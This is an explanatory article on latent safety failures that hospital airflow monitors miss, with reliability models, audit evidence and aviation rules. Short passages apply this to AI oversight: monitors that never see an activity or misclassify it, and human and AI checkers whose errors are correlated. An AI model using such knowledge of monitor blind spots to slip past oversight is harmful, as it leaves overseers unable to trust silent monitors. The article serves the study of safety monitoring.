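# Latent safety failures that automated monitoring misses: evidence from hospitals and its implications for AI oversight

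## What a latent safety failure is and how monitoring is supposed to catch it

A latent safety failure is a safety-critical condition or protection that has failed, or left its safe range, without anyone responsible knowing. Hospitals depend on many safety-critical conditions, such as the temperature of a vaccine refrigerator, a patient's heart rhythm and the air pressure in certain rooms. They monitor many of these automatically, but a condition can still leave its safe range and stay there while the monitor is running.

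Hospitals keep airborne infection isolation rooms at lower air pressure than their surroundings so that infectious air does not flow out. Suppose a patient with tuberculosis is in one of these rooms. A display on the corridor wall shows negative pressure, which means that air is flowing in from the corridor. But air is actually flowing out under the door, and no alarm has sounded. Pavelchak, DePersis and colleagues, in *Identification of Factors That Disrupt Negative Air Pressurization of Respiratory Isolation Rooms*, found air moving in the opposite direction to what the monitor indicated at 19 of 38 monitored rooms in New York State.

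### How an isolation room works

Fans supply air to the room through one set of ducts and remove it through another. If the exhaust exceeds the supply, air is drawn in from outside the room to make up the difference, and in a well-sealed room most of it comes through the gap under the door. Curry TB Center's *Tuberculosis Infection Control*, a manual for clinics and hospitals, gives the flows for one small room. The supply duct delivers 160 cubic feet of air a minute. The exhaust removes 210, and the fan in the adjoining bathroom removes another 50. The other 100 cubic feet a minute enters under the closed door. The same flows replace the room's air about 15 times an hour, which dilutes whatever the patient coughs into it. Good dilution does not ensure containment, however, because a room with high exhaust and even higher supply will dilute its air well but push some of it into the corridor.

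In its *Summary of Recommendations* (2003), the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention told hospitals to keep these rooms at least 2.5 pascals below the pressure of the corridor. Standard 170, the ventilation standard that American designers use, sets the same minimum. However, ASHE (2025), the hospital engineers' society that co-publishes the standard, notes that authorities in different places enforce different editions.

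The required pressure difference is tiny compared with atmospheric pressure, which is about 100,000 pascals. Lifting a barometer by 20 centimetres changes its reading by roughly the required difference. Elevators, doors and open windows can disturb it, so engineers often set rooms to 12.5 pascals, according to the Curry TB Center. A difference of 25 pascals requires stronger fans and ducts and a very tightly sealed room. Sealing affects how large a difference a room can hold. *A performance assessment of airborne infection isolation rooms* (Saravia, Raynor and Streifel, 2007) recorded an average of 4.4 pascals in rooms with solid ceilings and 2.0 in rooms with dropped ones.

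A room's airflow also changes over time. Dust and lint collect on the exhaust grille and the seals between ducts start to leak, which weakens the exhaust and reduces the inward flow. *Do your isolation rooms have proper ventilation?* describes a hospital where a television below the exhaust return had disturbed the airflow in one room. People in a room can't feel a pressure change of a few pascals, so hospitals need an instrument to detect it.

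### The monitoring chain

The monitoring chain is the series of steps that a warning depends on: measure the condition, compare it with a limit, signal, notice the signal, act on it and confirm the repair. If any step fails, the air can be left flowing the wrong way.

In most electronic monitors, a sensor sends its measurements to a control panel beside the door, according to HFM Magazine's *Planning and maintaining hospital air isolation rooms*. The Curry TB Center warns that some pressure devices on the market are not accurate at 2.5 pascals, and badly connected tubing will make even a good instrument give a wrong reading. A sensor can also be in the wrong place, which is a familiar problem with sensors that staff attach to patients.

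The device then compares the reading with a limit that somebody chose. If an installer sets the alarm to trip at zero instead of 2.5 pascals, the room can lose its entire pressure margin before the alarm sounds. If the limit is too tight, every passing elevator may set off the alarm.

Next, the device has to signal, and the signal has to reach staff. The Joint Commission's *Medical device alarm safety in hospitals* (2013), an alert from the body that accredits US hospitals, covers 98 reports of alarm-related harm, some with more than one cause. In 36 of them someone had wrongly turned the alarm off, and in 25 the alarm could not be heard everywhere staff needed to hear it. Improper settings, a fault of the previous step, were a factor in 21. An isolation room's alarm may sound at the door or be sent through the building's ventilation controls. If it goes only to an engineering office, nobody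 receives it when the office is empty.

A person must then notice the alarm. Depending on the unit, there can be several hundred alarm signals per patient per day, and many devices make similar sounds, so staff may not notice another tone from a corridor panel.

A nurse who hears the panel may still not act, assuming that a colleague has just gone in to respond. Observers often find it hard to tell such a case from one in which the nurse never heard the sound. The Joint Commission retells the story of a 60-year-old man in intensive care in 2010 whose racing heart and falling blood oxygen had set off alarms. Staff responded only after an hour, when another alarm signaled that he had stopped breathing.

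The last step is to repair the fault and confirm that the repair worked. GMHA, the public hospital authority on Guam, tells staff who find a failing room to send a work order to facilities management, which must clear the room before a patient may occupy it. Without a rule like that, a technician can adjust a damper and close the work order, and the room will be recorded as repaired even if air still flows outward.

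### Unobserved, misreported, unanswered

These breaks fall into three cases. A failure is unobserved if the monitor never detected the condition, misreported if the monitor detected it but reported it incorrectly, and unanswered if the monitor reported it but people did not respond. These cases need largely different remedies, because quieter alarms do not help in a room with no sensor, and installing a better sensor does not help when staff have stopped responding to alarms.

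Unobserved failures occur when coverage is incomplete. Coverage is the share of relevant places, times or activities that a monitor observes. In the New York audit, only 38 of the 140 rooms (27 percent) had a continuous monitor. Alarm logs cannot reveal unobserved failures because they record only alarms that went off. They are good evidence about unanswered alarms but poor evidence about misreporting, because a monitor that wrongly shows a room as safe sets off no alarm.

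Finding misreporting requires an independent check, which tests the condition itself without relying on the installed monitor. For an isolation room, the usual method is smoke. A nurse or maintenance worker holds a small tube near the floor, about five centimetres in front of the closed door, and gently squeezes out a puff. If the room is at negative pressure, the smoke flows under the door into the room. If the smoke hangs still or blows back, the room has failed, whatever the panel shows. A strip of tissue also works if no smoke is available. The Curry TB Center wants staff to do this check every day while a patient is in the room and treats the electronic monitor as a supplement. It adds that the CDC's rule of daily visual checks arose because pressure monitors performed poorly.

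A smoke test shows the direction of airflow but only roughly its speed, and it covers only a few seconds of the day, while an electronic monitor runs through the night. The two work well together because they fail for different reasons.

Both the wall pressure monitor and the portable gauge that technicians use to test it can give a false reading if the tubing is not connected properly. A technician who attaches the portable gauge to the same bad tube may therefore see two matching but wrong numbers. When two checks tend to make errors on the same cases, their errors are correlated, and the second check adds less protection than it seems to.

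An alarm that someone has switched off falls between two kinds of break. It misreports the condition, because staff take its silence to mean that all is well. But people often switch alarms off after answering too many that did not matter, which also links this break to unanswered alarms.

### Reason's active failures and latent conditions

Safety researchers use the word "latent" largely because of James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester. In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, Reason (1990) distinguished two ways people contribute to disasters. Active failures are errors and rule violations with an immediate bad effect, usually by people at the front line such as pilots, train drivers and control room staff. Latent failures are decisions or actions whose damage may lie dormant for a long time, until it combines with a local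 trigger to get through the system's defences. They come mostly from people far from the scene, such as designers, managers, regulators and maintenance staff. Reason drew on an industry analysis of 180 events at nuclear plants, which found that operators had initiated only about 8 percent of the 387 root causes.

Ten years later, Reason (2000) applied the scheme to medicine in *Human error* and used the term "latent conditions". The article contains the well-known picture of defences as slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. An accident can happen only when the holes in many slices line up. Latent conditions make mistakes more likely, for instance through understaffing or time pressure, and they also leave lasting holes in the defences. Reason's first example of such a hole is untrustworthy alarms and indicators.

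Reason also compared latent failures to "resident pathogens" in a body. In the 1990 paper, he called the comparison "far from being a workable theory" and said that it would fail if investigators could recognize the pathogens only after an accident. That worry applies to any hidden failure, but it has less force for an isolation room, where anyone with a smoke tube can check for a failure before someone is hurt.

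"Latent safety failure" is a narrower term than either of Reason's. It refers to the failed condition, not the decisions that led to it, and applies only while no one responsible knows about the condition. Suppose a hospital buys a monitor that is not accurate at 2.5 pascals. In Reason's sense, there is a latent failure from the day of the purchase, even while the room works perfectly. The latent safety failure begins when the air starts flowing outward and nobody realizes. It ends when someone responsible finds out, even if the air flows outward for another week, because the hospital then has a known hazard. Chronic understaffing is a latent condition for Reason, but it is not a latent safety failure if everyone on the ward knows about it.

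### Why people stop checking

A false alarm reports a condition that is not present. A non-actionable alarm, true or false, calls for no response. For example, opening the door of an isolation room immediately removes the pressure difference, so an alarm that sounds as a nurse walks in is true, but the nurse only needs to let the door close. Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are true. If a panel sounds 50 times in a month and the pressure really has dropped 40 of those times, its positive predictive value is 80 percent. If 38 of those 40 alarms were caused by somebody walking in, only 2 of the 50 needed a response, and staff will remember the panel as one whose alarms rarely need a response.

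Alarm fatigue is when people respond to alarms more slowly, or not at all, after exposure to many that needed no response. The Joint Commission cites an estimate that 85 to 99 percent of alarm signals need no clinical intervention, though these alarms are not necessarily false.

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less because it usually works. Margaret Oxtoby, who directed New York State's tuberculosis control bureau and took part in the audit there, described the temptation to trust that "any high-tech device with a readout will tell us the truth" (*Daily testing ordered for TB isolation rooms*, Hospital Employee Health, 1999).

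The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "normalization of deviance" to describe how a group comes to treat a departure from a safety rule as normal because no harm has followed. If staff prop open an isolation room's door on a busy shift and nobody falls ill, they do it with less thought the next time, and after some months they do it routinely.

Isolation rooms are prone to that process because a leak seldom causes visible harm. Oxtoby said that the state had found no health care workers exposed to infectious tuberculosis because of faulty airflow. But the Curry TB Center points to documented hospital outbreaks in which failed ventilation controls played a part. A ward that relies on infections to reveal faulty airflow may not discover the problem for years.

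### Why the evidence comes from hospitals

Hospitals have many copies of the same protection, can test it independently and inexpensively, and have a duty to record the results. The CDC tells them to document their pressure checks, and California's workplace safety regulator requires them to keep such records for at least five years. Accident databases add cases that ended badly. The 98 reports to The Joint Commission from January 2009 to June 2012 included 80 deaths, and a US Food and Drug Administration database holds 566 reports of alarm-related deaths from January 2005 to June 2010. Neither number can be used to calculate a rate, because most reporting to the Joint Commission is voluntary and experts think the federal count is too low.

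People who oversee AI systems also rely on automated monitors, often other AI models, to flag unsafe behavior. When a monitor raises no alert, they need to know whether nothing is wrong, the monitor never received data on the activity, or it received the data and misclassified the activity. A nurse can check an isolation room with a puff of smoke, but it is much less clear what equivalent check would work for an AI system.

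## Models of how failures stay hidden

If the airflow in an isolation room reverses and the wall monitor does not show it, air keeps flowing outward until somebody tests the room. How long that lasts depends on how often such failures occur and how often people test. Engineers have formulas for this because much industrial safety equipment, such as emergency shutdown valves, sits idle for years and may be broken when a plant needs it.

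### How long a hidden failure lasts

Suppose a device fails silently r times a year on average, and somebody tests it every T years and repairs it if it has failed. When rT is small, the chance of a failure between two tests is about rT. The failure is about equally likely to come at any point between the tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval. The device therefore spends about rT/2 of its time failed, on average.

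At one failure every ten years (r = 0.1), the results are:

| Time between tests | Average share of time failed | Equivalent per year |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 5% | 18 days |
| One month | 0.4% | 36 hours |
| One day | 0.014% | 1.2 hours |

The exact formula, 1 − (1 − e^(−rT))/(rT), gives 4.8 percent for yearly tests, so the shortcut is good enough here.

In *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, Lundteigen and Rausand derive the same result and calculate how rarely a test finds a failure. A component that fails twice in a million hours and is tested once a year will pass about 56 tests, on average, before it fails one. A site with 25 such components can expect to find a failure about every two years. A technician who looks after only one of them could go a whole career without finding a fault, and might reasonably begin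 to doubt that the test is useful.

The formula assumes a constant failure rate, so it leaves out ageing. It also assumes that each test finds every failure, that repair makes the device as good as new, and that testing and repair take almost no time. Ignoring repair time can matter. Lundteigen and Rausand describe a safety valve in a subsea oil well that fails 8 times per million hours and is tested every six months. Hidden failures put it out of action for about 1.8 percent of the time. Each repair takes a month because the operator has to hire a rig, and this delay adds another 0.6 percent. During that month, though, the operator knows that the valve is out of action and can shut in the well.

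Testing a device also does little good if the device is needed before the next test. *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, gives a rule of thumb for equipment that a plant seldom needs: the number of times a year the plant needs it, multiplied by the years between tests, should be far below 1. An isolation room with an infectious patient cannot meet that condition, because it has to work all the time. A failure exposes people immediately, and frequent testing can only shorten the exposure.

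### Failures that the test cannot find

The riskiest of these assumptions is that the test finds every failure. Gabriel, Hildebrandt and Menck (2016), in *PFD Calculation Considering Imperfect Proof Tests*, call it "overly optimistic" for many chemical plants, where a full test might mean deliberately upsetting the process, which can be dangerous. Technicians may instead inspect a valve from outside and check that it moves, without opening it or testing it for leaks. Any failure they miss remains until somebody overhauls or replaces the device. Gabriel and colleagues estimate that this takes 15 to 20 years in typical cases, and that in the worst cases the failure remains for the whole life of the plant.

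*Effects on PFDavg* (2021), a paper from the control-system maker Yokogawa, gives the standard formula for the share of time that a device is out of action: the rate of failures that the test can find times half the test interval, plus the rate of the others times half the time to replacement. For the device that fails once in ten years, with a monthly test that finds 90 percent of failures and a replacement after 15 years, the failures that the test can find put it out of action about 0.4 percent of the time, and the others 7.5 percent. Daily tests would almost eliminate the 0.4 percent but would not change the 7.5 percent. The owner would gain far more from a monthly test of a different kind that could find some of the remaining failures.

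The same applies to devices that test themselves. Many electronic monitors run a self-diagnosis every few seconds and signal faults such as a broken wire or a dead sensor. If self-diagnosis catches 90 percent of the same device's failures and staff repair each one within eight hours, those failures put it out of action less than 0.01 percent of the time. The other 10 percent stay hidden until the next outside test, and if that test is yearly, they put the device out of action 0.5 percent of the time. The failures it can't detect therefore account for about 98 percent of its time out of action, and they should determine how and how often people test it from outside.

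An isolation room pressure monitor's self-diagnosis will not detect that an installer ran the pressure tube to the wrong place, because the sensor works, the wiring is sound and the displayed reading looks plausible. Releasing a puff of smoke at the door would reveal the error, but a smoke test at noon would not reveal that a timer switches the fan off at midnight.

### Why most alarms are false when danger is rare

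A monitor that checks constantly avoids the long wait between tests, but most of its alarms can be false if the danger is rare. Suppose a dangerous condition is present in 1 of every 1,000 checks, and the monitor detects 99 percent of dangerous conditions but gives a false alarm in 5 percent of safe checks. In 100,000 checks, it sounds for 99 of the 100 dangerous ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 safe ones. Only 99 of the 5,094 alarms are true, a positive predictive value of about 2 percent.

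In general, the positive predictive value is dp / (dp + f(1 − p)), where p is the share of checks with a dangerous condition, d is the share of those that the monitor detects, and f is the share of safe checks that set off a false alarm. Better detection hardly changes the result, because a monitor that caught every dangerous condition would still have a positive predictive value of about 2 percent. To make half the alarms true, the designer would have to cut false alarms from 5 percent of safe checks to about 0.1 percent. Making the hospital safer lowers the value further. If better maintenance reduces dangerous conditions to 1 check in 10,000, the same monitor's positive predictive value falls to 0.2 percent.

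If staff follow every alarm with another test that has the same error rates but makes its errors independently, they confirm 98 of the 99 true alarms and only about 250 of the false ones. The positive predictive value rises to 28 percent, but staff miss one more danger in every 100. The follow-up test provides none of this gain if it is a portable gauge on the same faulty tube.

In this example, the monitor stays silent in 94,906 checks and is wrong in only one of them. But the calculation assumes that the monitor misses 1 danger in 100 at random, independently at each check, and real misses tend to cluster. A monitor with a blocked tube may miss the danger at every check in one room for months, while the monitors in neighbouring rooms miss nothing. The average detection rate across all the monitors can still be 99 percent, even though staff outside that room can't rely on its monitor's silence.

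### When two checks miss the same thing

The usual way to reduce missed hazards is to add a second check. If the first check misses a fraction *a* of hazards, the second misses a fraction *b*, and their errors are independent, then both checks miss a fraction *a* × *b*.

Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, uses this multiplication to argue that an imperfect AI can still make a laboratory safer by checking alongside a person. If the person misses 20 percent of hazards and the AI misses 30 percent, together they miss 6 percent, but only if their errors are independent. Radpour recognizes this and calls correlated errors the most dangerous case, as when people defer uncritically to a wrong AI. Radpour also says that an advisory AI's errors are largely uncorrelated with human lapses of attention, but does not measure the correlation.

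The effect of correlation is easy to calculate. Score each hazard 1 if a check misses it and 0 if not, and let c be the correlation between the two sets of scores. The share that both miss is then

P = ab + c·√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b)).

For a = 0.2 and b = 0.3, the square root is about 0.18. A correlation of 0.5 therefore raises the joint miss rate by about 9 percentage points, from 6 to about 15 percent. The table applies the same correlation to all three of Radpour's cases.

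| Case | Human misses | AI misses | Both miss, independent errors (Radpour) | Both miss, correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker AI | 20% | 40% | 8% | 18% |
| Average AI | 20% | 30% | 6% | 15% |
| Tired human on a night shift | 50% | 30% | 15% | 26% |

If the person misses 20 of 100 hazards and the AI catches 70 of the 100, the AI catches 14 of the 20 that the person missed when their errors are independent. With a correlation of 0.5, it catches only about 5 of those 20, because the person had already seen about 65 of the 70 hazards it catches. At a correlation of about 0.76, it would catch none of the 20. Correlation can also be negative. If the AI were strong exactly where the person is weak, the two could in principle miss nothing together. An accuracy score for the AI alone does not distinguish between these cases.

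Physical equipment has the same problem. Lundteigen and Rausand consider a system with three pressure transmitters that works as long as any two of them do. Each transmitter fails on average once in a million hours and is tested yearly. If a tenth of those failures come from a common cause that disables all three together, that tenth accounts for about 87 percent of the system's failure probability. The system is then about 9 times less likely than a single transmitter to be out of action when needed, compared with 57 times if all failures were independent. That is still a large improvement, but a fourth identical transmitter would add very little.

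A second check also adds false alarms, and their effects can add up. Radpour treats them as friction that is minor compared with a missed hazard, which is fair for a single alarm. Suppose, though, that staff must respond whenever either check sounds, and that each gives false alarms in 5 percent of safe cases. If the errors are independent, nearly 10 percent of safe cases will produce a false alarm. If 1 case in 1,000 is dangerous, only about 1 alarm in 100 will be true. People who learn to ignore such alarms will also ignore some that matter, which will raise the joint miss rate again in a way the formula leaves out.

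### Swiss cheese with aligned holes

Reason expressed the same idea of multiplied layers by picturing defences as slices of Swiss cheese. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* treats the holes as lining up by chance. On that assumption, three layers that each fail 10 percent of the time will fail together 0.1 percent of the time.

Critics usually object that the layers are rarely independent. If a hospital cuts its maintenance staff, the wall monitors may go uncalibrated, the daily smoke tests may lapse and work orders may wait for weeks, so one decision has weakened three layers. If such a common cause disables all three layers 1 percent of the time, and each layer fails 10 percent of the time overall, all three will fail together more than ten times as often as multiplying their failure rates would predict.

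Reason's theory can accommodate this, since understaffing is one of its own examples of a latent condition, but the Swiss cheese diagram makes that easy to forget. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* explains that the diagram shows both management decisions and frontline errors as holes in the slices. A bad management decision then looks like a hole in one slice, even though it may have caused holes in the same place in several slices. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* classes the Swiss cheese model as a chain-of-event model and warns that a model's assumptions shape how an investigation proceeds and what it concludes. An investigator who looks for one hole per slice will probably find one in each, and may recommend a separate repair for each hole when they all have the same cause.

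### Whether more safeguards make a system safer

The sociologist Charles Perrow went further and argued that some systems will have serious accidents however many layers they have. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), prompted by the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he attributed these accidents to complexity and tight coupling. A complex system has parts that interact in ways its designers and operators did not foresee. A tightly coupled system has little slack, so one step follows another before anyone can work out what is happening. When a system has both properties, small failures will eventually combine into a large one. Perrow thought society should radically redesign such systems or, if it could not, give up the most dangerous ones.

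This argument implies that redundancy can be a hazard, because every added alarm or backup is another part that can fail or interact with the rest. The political scientist Scott Sagan later described two further ways redundancy can backfire. People may take less care when they know somebody else is also checking, and managers may use the extra safety margin to run the system faster.

The best-known reply came from Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts at the University of California, Berkeley. They studied US aircraft carriers, air traffic control and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, which all used dangerous technology but had few catastrophes. Roberts proposed calling an organization "high reliability" if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and had not. Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and others later tried to explain how such organizations avoid catastrophe.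 They described people who treat small anomalies as symptoms of a wider problem, keep checking that safety barriers still work, and let whoever knows most make the decision in an emergency.

The two schools agree that complexity and tight coupling can produce accidents but disagree about whether good management can prevent them, and the evidence doesn't settle the question. The Berkeley group chose organizations with good records, so their studies can't show how many others had the same habits and failed anyway. An organization with undiscovered latent failures would also have a good record until something set them off. No number of safe years could refute Perrow's claim, because he predicts only that an accident will happen eventually.

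An isolation room is a poor example of Perrow's problem. Its airflow depends on doors, elevators and neighbouring fans, but when it fails, staff usually have a few minutes to close a door or move the patient. Perrow's warning still applies to the choice of safeguard. A smoke tube adds almost nothing that can go wrong in the rest of the building, whereas an alarm that runs through the ventilation controls adds software, network connections and settings, each of which can fail silently.

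### How aviation limits latent failures

US aviation regulators define latent failures in law and set a numerical limit on some of them. In 2024, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rewrote 14 CFR 25.1309, its rule on large airplanes' systems. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which contains the new text, describes latent failures as those "not detected or annunciated when they occur" and says that weak design standards for them contributed to some accidents and other incidents. Under the old rules, the agency could certify an airplane with a latent failure that could cause a catastrophe after just one more failure. European regulators adopted similar limits in 2020.

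The rule's strictest requirements apply to "significant" latent failures, which could combine with other specific failures or events to produce a hazardous or catastrophic condition. The manufacturer must eliminate these failures as far as practical and minimize how long any that remain can stay hidden. These requirements don't apply if the system would still meet the rule's main safety targets with the latent failure already present.

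Further limits apply where two failures are enough to cause a catastrophe and either could stay hidden for more than one flight. The manufacturer must show that adding more fault tolerance is impractical. It must also show that, once one latent failure exists, the remaining failures needed for the catastrophe are "remote", which in FAA guidance means a probability of at most about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour. The latent failures that could combine with any given active failure must have a total probability of at most 1 in 1,000.

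These limits add to the general requirements that no single failure may cause a catastrophe and that any catastrophic condition must be "extremely improbable", or about one in a billion per flight hour. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the guidance that accompanies the rule, shows how the probabilities combine. If the latent failure has a probability of 1 in 1,000, the other failure may occur no more than about once in a million flight hours. If the other failure occurs ten times as often, the latent one must be ten times less likely.

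The FAA first proposed applying the 1-in-1,000 limit to every significant latent failure. Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, objected that this would be a burden even where four or five separate failures would have to coincide. The final rule therefore applies the limit only to the two-failure case, and the guidance lists it as one acceptable way to comply in other cases. Under the guidance, an item's failure rate multiplied by its exposure time must not exceed 1/1,000. Exposure time is the time between one confirmation that the item works and the next.

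This is rT rather than rT/2 because it describes the end of the interval, when a hidden failure is most likely. If hospitals applied the same limit to a device that fails once in ten years, they would have to test it at least every 3.65 days. The CDC's daily visual check of an occupied isolation room would meet that standard, but a monthly check would leave an interval eight times too long.

The Curry TB Center ranks daily smoke tests above electronic monitors, but the FAA prefers monitors for aircraft and calls periodic checks undesirable as a substitute for practical and reliable failure monitoring. Much of the difference is due to reliability, since the Curry TB Center had less reliable monitors in mind. An aircraft manufacturer must treat the loss of a warning as a failure in its own right. If an unannounced failure would be catastrophic, the chance that both the system and its warning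 fail must be about one in a billion per flight hour. The FAA also accepts that testing can do harm. If meeting the 1-in-1,000 limit would require invasive work beside the runway, where mistakes are more likely, it allows a longer interval between tests so that a proper maintenance facility can do the work.

The guidance also treats a set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. It lists possible common causes, such as a shared sensor, a lost power supply, leaking fluid and maintenance errors. A manufacturer therefore may not simply multiply two small probabilities without showing independence. By that standard, Radpour's 6 percent would need evidence that the person and the AI miss different hazards.

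### What the models need from the field

Some conclusions hold whatever the exact numbers are. Testing more often doesn't help find failures that the test can't detect. When danger is rare, false alarms must be even rarer for most alarms to be real. Using two checks whose errors are strongly correlated helps little more than using the better one alone. A hospital can use these results to decide where to look first, before collecting any data.

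Someone has to measure the failure rate, the share of failures that a test finds and the correlation between two checks, because the models don't supply them. The correlation is especially hard to measure because it requires a set of hazards that a third method has already identified. Among 100 known hazards, the person and the AI in Radpour's model would both miss about 6 if their errors were independent and about 15 at a correlation of 0.5. Nobody would see that difference in ordinary work, because nobody would know about the hazards that both missed.

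The models are weakest on the human part of monitoring. The FAA does not currently consider it feasible to assign probabilities to errors by crews or maintenance workers. Manufacturers must instead show that people will recognize a warning and can reasonably be expected to act on it in time. In a hospital, people must notice the alarm, act on it and confirm the repair, so a calculation that covers only the equipment omits these steps.

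Even for equipment, field results can differ greatly from the model's predictions. In the New York audit, half of the wall monitors showed the wrong airflow direction. At one failure every ten years, the exact formula would give that result only if about 16 years passed between effective tests. Perhaps the monitors failed much more often, or many had been wrong since installation. The formula cannot account for monitors that never worked, because it treats every device as working at the start.

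## Audits of hospital rooms and refrigerators against their monitors

The failure rates used in the formulas have to come from real buildings. An auditor independently checks many rooms or refrigerators against the standard to find the share that fail. To find out how often the monitors are wrong, the auditor must also record what each monitor shows at the time of the check.

When a monitor's reading conflicts with the auditor's test, the reading is either falsely reassuring or a false alarm. An audit that reports only the total number of conflicts doesn't show how many were of each kind.

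### Smoke tests in New York

Pavelchak and colleagues report that workplace hygiene specialists from the New York State Department of Health visited 38 facilities between 1992 and 1998 and tested 140 rooms used for respiratory isolation. The specialists used smoke at each door to see which way the air was flowing, and asked each facility how it maintained and checked its rooms. Air was flowing outward in 38 percent of the rooms, or about 53.

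In 54 percent of the failed rooms the ventilation was out of balance, meaning that nobody had adjusted the supply and exhaust flows to keep air moving inward. Shared anterooms (lobbies between isolation rooms and the corridor) contributed to the failure in 14 percent and turbulent airflow in 11 percent. In another 10 percent, or about five rooms, the automatic ventilation control system was inaccurate. Balancing the system did not guarantee inward flow, so a contractor's certificate of balancing is weak evidence that air flows inward at the door.

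The team attributed about 14 of the 19 reversed readings at the 38 monitored rooms to the limitations of the instrument and about 5 to malfunction. Maintenance can fix a malfunction, but it cannot make a device reliable if the device is unable to measure such small pressures. Changing brands would not solve the problem either, since Hospital Employee Health reported that the shortcomings were not specific to any manufacturer or design.

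The figure of one half comes from only 38 monitors. If the rooms were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about a third to two thirds. The real uncertainty is larger, because rooms in one building often have the same model of monitor and the same installer. Of the 140 rooms, 40 percent were in correctional facilities and 1 percent in nursing homes, so the result is not a rate for hospitals. Hospital Employee Health also describes the visits as tuberculosis investigations. If the department went mainly to places where it already had reason to worry, its sample would look worse than the state as a whole.

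Pavelchak and colleagues do not report in their abstract how many of the 19 wrong readings were falsely reassuring, meaning that the monitor showed no leak in a leaking room. If the monitored rooms leaked as often as all the rooms together, about 14 of the 38 were leaking, so at least 5 of the wrong readings must have been false alarms. All 19 could have been falsely reassuring only if at least half of the monitored rooms leaked. That is possible, for instance if facilities put monitors in their more troublesome rooms, but the abstract does not show that 50 percent of the monitors missed a leak.

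A patient infectious with drug-resistant tuberculosis was staying in a room where a state-of-the-art computerized system both monitored and controlled the ventilation. The system malfunctioned, and the facility found out because its infection control staff tested the room with smoke every day. Combining monitoring and control in one system is risky because both may depend on the same sensor. If that sensor is wrong, the controller will adjust the fans until the reading looks right, and the display will show that same reading.

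### A second comparison, in California

The California Department of Health Services' *Tuberculosis in Health Care Workers* (1999) reports a five-year study of three hospitals in the San Francisco Bay Area. The study's staff also compared monitors with actual airflow and found that the monitors showed the wrong direction in 12 percent of 67 rooms. *Implementation and Effects of CDC Guidelines* (2001), a review by the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, gives the count as 8 rooms.

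In the California study, 8 of 67 monitors were wrong, or about one in eight. The confidence interval for that rate is roughly 6 to 22 percent, which does not overlap with New York's, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The sites may explain it, since the New York study included jails and prisons, while the California study covered three hospitals that had agreed to years of outside scrutiny. The devices may also have differed. Pooling the two studies would give 27 wrong monitors in 105, or about a quarter, but that rate would not describe either place. It is safer to conclude that error rates vary widely and that each hospital has to test its own monitors.

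The Californian team also found that none of the hospitals had given staff written procedures or training on what to do when a monitor sounded or broke down, so even an accurate alarm might have achieved little. The team also checked rooms while tuberculosis patients were isolated in them. Of 154 rooms that were mechanically capable of negative pressure, 11 percent did not have it at the time. Checking occupied rooms is more useful for estimating exposure than testing whatever rooms are available, because a leak from an empty room doesn't expose anyone.

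A table in *Environmental and Occupational Health Response to SARS, Taiwan, 2003* (Esswein, Kiefer and colleagues, 2004) lists a similar mismatch. US hygienists visited hospitals in southern Taiwan during the SARS epidemic and used smoke to test as many patient rooms as they could. They recorded one hospital, with 29 basic isolation rooms, as having pressure monitors but no negative pressure. They did not record what the monitors showed, so the case is evidence only that a monitor's presence does not guarantee a working room.

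### The order for daily smoke tests

In 1999, New York's health department ordered hospitals to smoke-test every isolation room daily while it held a potentially infectious tuberculosis patient, even if the room had an electronic monitor. Oxtoby, the state's tuberculosis control director, told Hospital Employee Health that one or two faulty rooms would have counted as exceptions, but the problems "did not seem to be uncommon".

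New York's order went further than federal guidance by removing an exception for hospitals with pressure sensors. Under the CDC's 1994 guidelines, a hospital that relied on smoke or other visual checks had to test an occupied room daily, while one with pressure sensors had to verify them with smoke or a separate pressure measurement only once a month. Installing a monitor therefore reduced the number of independent checks, even though the monitor itself needed checking.

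A spokesman for the federal institute for workplace safety research said at the time that nobody had ever notified it of problems with airflow monitors. Faults may have been rare outside New York, but it is equally possible that few people had looked for them, since a hospital that trusts its panels has no reason to complain about them. The Californian results favor the second explanation.

The department then surveyed acute-care hospitals. Pavelchak, Cummings and colleagues (2001) concluded in *Negative-Pressure Monitoring of Tuberculosis Isolation Rooms Within New York State Hospitals* that the survey's findings supported daily smoke testing. The survey partly answers the objection about prisons, but the department that conducted it had also issued the order, so it is not independent confirmation.

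A smoke test is simple, but people can do it badly. *Airborne Infection Isolation Rooms*, a chapter of the Curry International Tuberculosis Center manual that supplied the airflow figures for a typical room, advises staff to repeat the test at least three times, until the results agree, and to check every door, including the wide ones for beds. If the room has an anteroom, they should test at the inner door with both doors shut. They must release the smoke slowly, or its own momentum will carry it forward regardless of the airflow. Smoke that travels three feet in two seconds is moving at about 100 feet a minute, which is generally enough.

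When the pressure difference is close to zero, the airflow may change direction between one puff of smoke and the next, so a monitor reading and a smoke test taken a minute apart could disagree even if both were correct. This may explain some of New York's 19 mismatches, although a room that close to neutral pressure is not safe either.

The same chapter contains a teaching case about why one passing test is not enough. A billing clerk at a tuberculosis clinic tests positive for infection, and the manager uses a piece of tissue to find that air is blowing out of the isolation room down the corridor. An engineer replaces a failing exhaust fan and measures more exhaust than supply, but a smoke test still shows no inward flow. The window is slightly open, and air moves inward once she closes it. An auditor who came that afternoon would have passed the room, but staff keep testing daily and over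 the next two weeks see the flow weaken until it stops.

### How often isolation rooms fail

Most audits of isolation rooms test the room without comparing the result with a monitor's reading. They show how many faults there are for a monitor to detect, but not how often monitors give misleading readings.

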